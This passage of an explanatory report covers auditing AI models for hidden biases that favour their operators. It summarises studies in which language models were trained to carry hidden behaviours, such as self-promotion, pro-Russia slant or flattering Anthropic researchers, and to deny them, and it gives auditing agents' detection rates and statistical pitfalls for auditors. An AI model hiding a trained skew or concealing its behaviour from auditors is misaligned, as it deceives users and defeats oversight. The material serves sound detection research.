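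*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Access seems to have mattered. Goyal and colleagues note that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send queries failed. But only one team had restricted access, so the result can't separate the effect of access from skill or luck.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger test with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. Some models promoted themselves, and others subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if one of the agent's ten guesses was right.

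The agent found the behaviour in 35.5 percent of attempts using ordinary chat alone, and in 58 percent with the best additional tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many text openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. The agent's success also depended heavily on how the model had been trained. It averaged 22.2 percent across all tools on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and been penalised for confessing.

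Tools that examine a model's internal calculations helped the agent with some models and made it slightly worse on others. In the earlier test, teams with the weights did better, but they also had the training data, which the agent did not. This may explain why the two results seem to conflict. The best tools in the newer test may have worked because they led models to reproduce something close to their training text.

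One of the hidden behaviours resembled a personalised skew. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, an AI company, and treated everybody else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat because it had little reason to pose as an Anthropic researcher. Another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated employees of different companies and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two of the models.

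Success rates on a commercial system could be lower or higher than these. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that the behaviours they planted through narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge during ordinary training, but a better agent might also find more of them. Even if one of ten guesses is correct, an auditor would still have to test all ten before accusing anyone. Theoretical work also shows that testing cannot find every planted behaviour.

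Sheshadri and colleagues knew which model they had started from, so they could check how often it showed the same behaviour before they trained it. Few auditors can do this. An auditor with only the finished product can see that a chatbot often recommends its maker's software, but not whether the maker trained it to do so.

### Innocent explanations

When an auditor does find a pattern that favours the operator, something other than a skew may have produced it. Different evidence excludes each of the usual alternatives:

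| Innocent explanation | Evidence that would exclude it |
|---|---|
| Chance, after the auditor tried many comparisons | The same pattern in new data, with the comparison chosen in advance |
| An accidental error that happens to help the operator | The error reverses when the operator's interest reverses |
| The conflicted cases are unusual in some other way | The pattern appears in the same share or product when only the operator's interest changes |
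| The favoured product has qualities the auditor can't see | Users choose it less often than others when it has the same position and price |
| The predictor favours a familiar brand | The advantage follows the sponsorship when the auditor picks sponsors at random |
| The prompt drew attention to the product by naming it | The advantage disappears when the prompt names the product without asking the chatbot to favour it |

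An auditor who runs many tests can mistake chance for skew without noticing. If she divides an app's unskewed forecasts into 20 groups by industry and tests each one at the 5 percent level, she should expect one false alarm on average. Reporting only that group would make the forecasts look skewed.

An auditor can also make the subtler mistake of reversing cause and effect. Suppose the share-price app's forecasts are noisy but not deliberately skewed, so some are too high by accident. Customers buy more of those shares from the app's owner. An auditor who looks up what the owner sold will find that the app's forecasts for those shares were too high. The owner will seem to have raised the forecasts to sell the shares, when the accidentally high forecasts caused the sales.

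She can separate these explanations by using the positions the owner held before it published each forecast. If the owner already held a large block of shares that it wanted to sell, and forecasts for such shares were too high, customers' reactions can't be the cause. The owner might still have accumulated shares that are hard to forecast, so she would also compare forecasts for the same share on days when the owner had some to sell and days when it had none. If she can run the model herself, a paired test avoids both problems, because she sets the position and nobody trades on the result.

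If a bias began by accident and the operator chose to keep it, an investigator can't tell from the forecasts alone when the operator found out. The investigator needs the firm's internal tests and messages, like the analysis the SEC obtained from Schwab.
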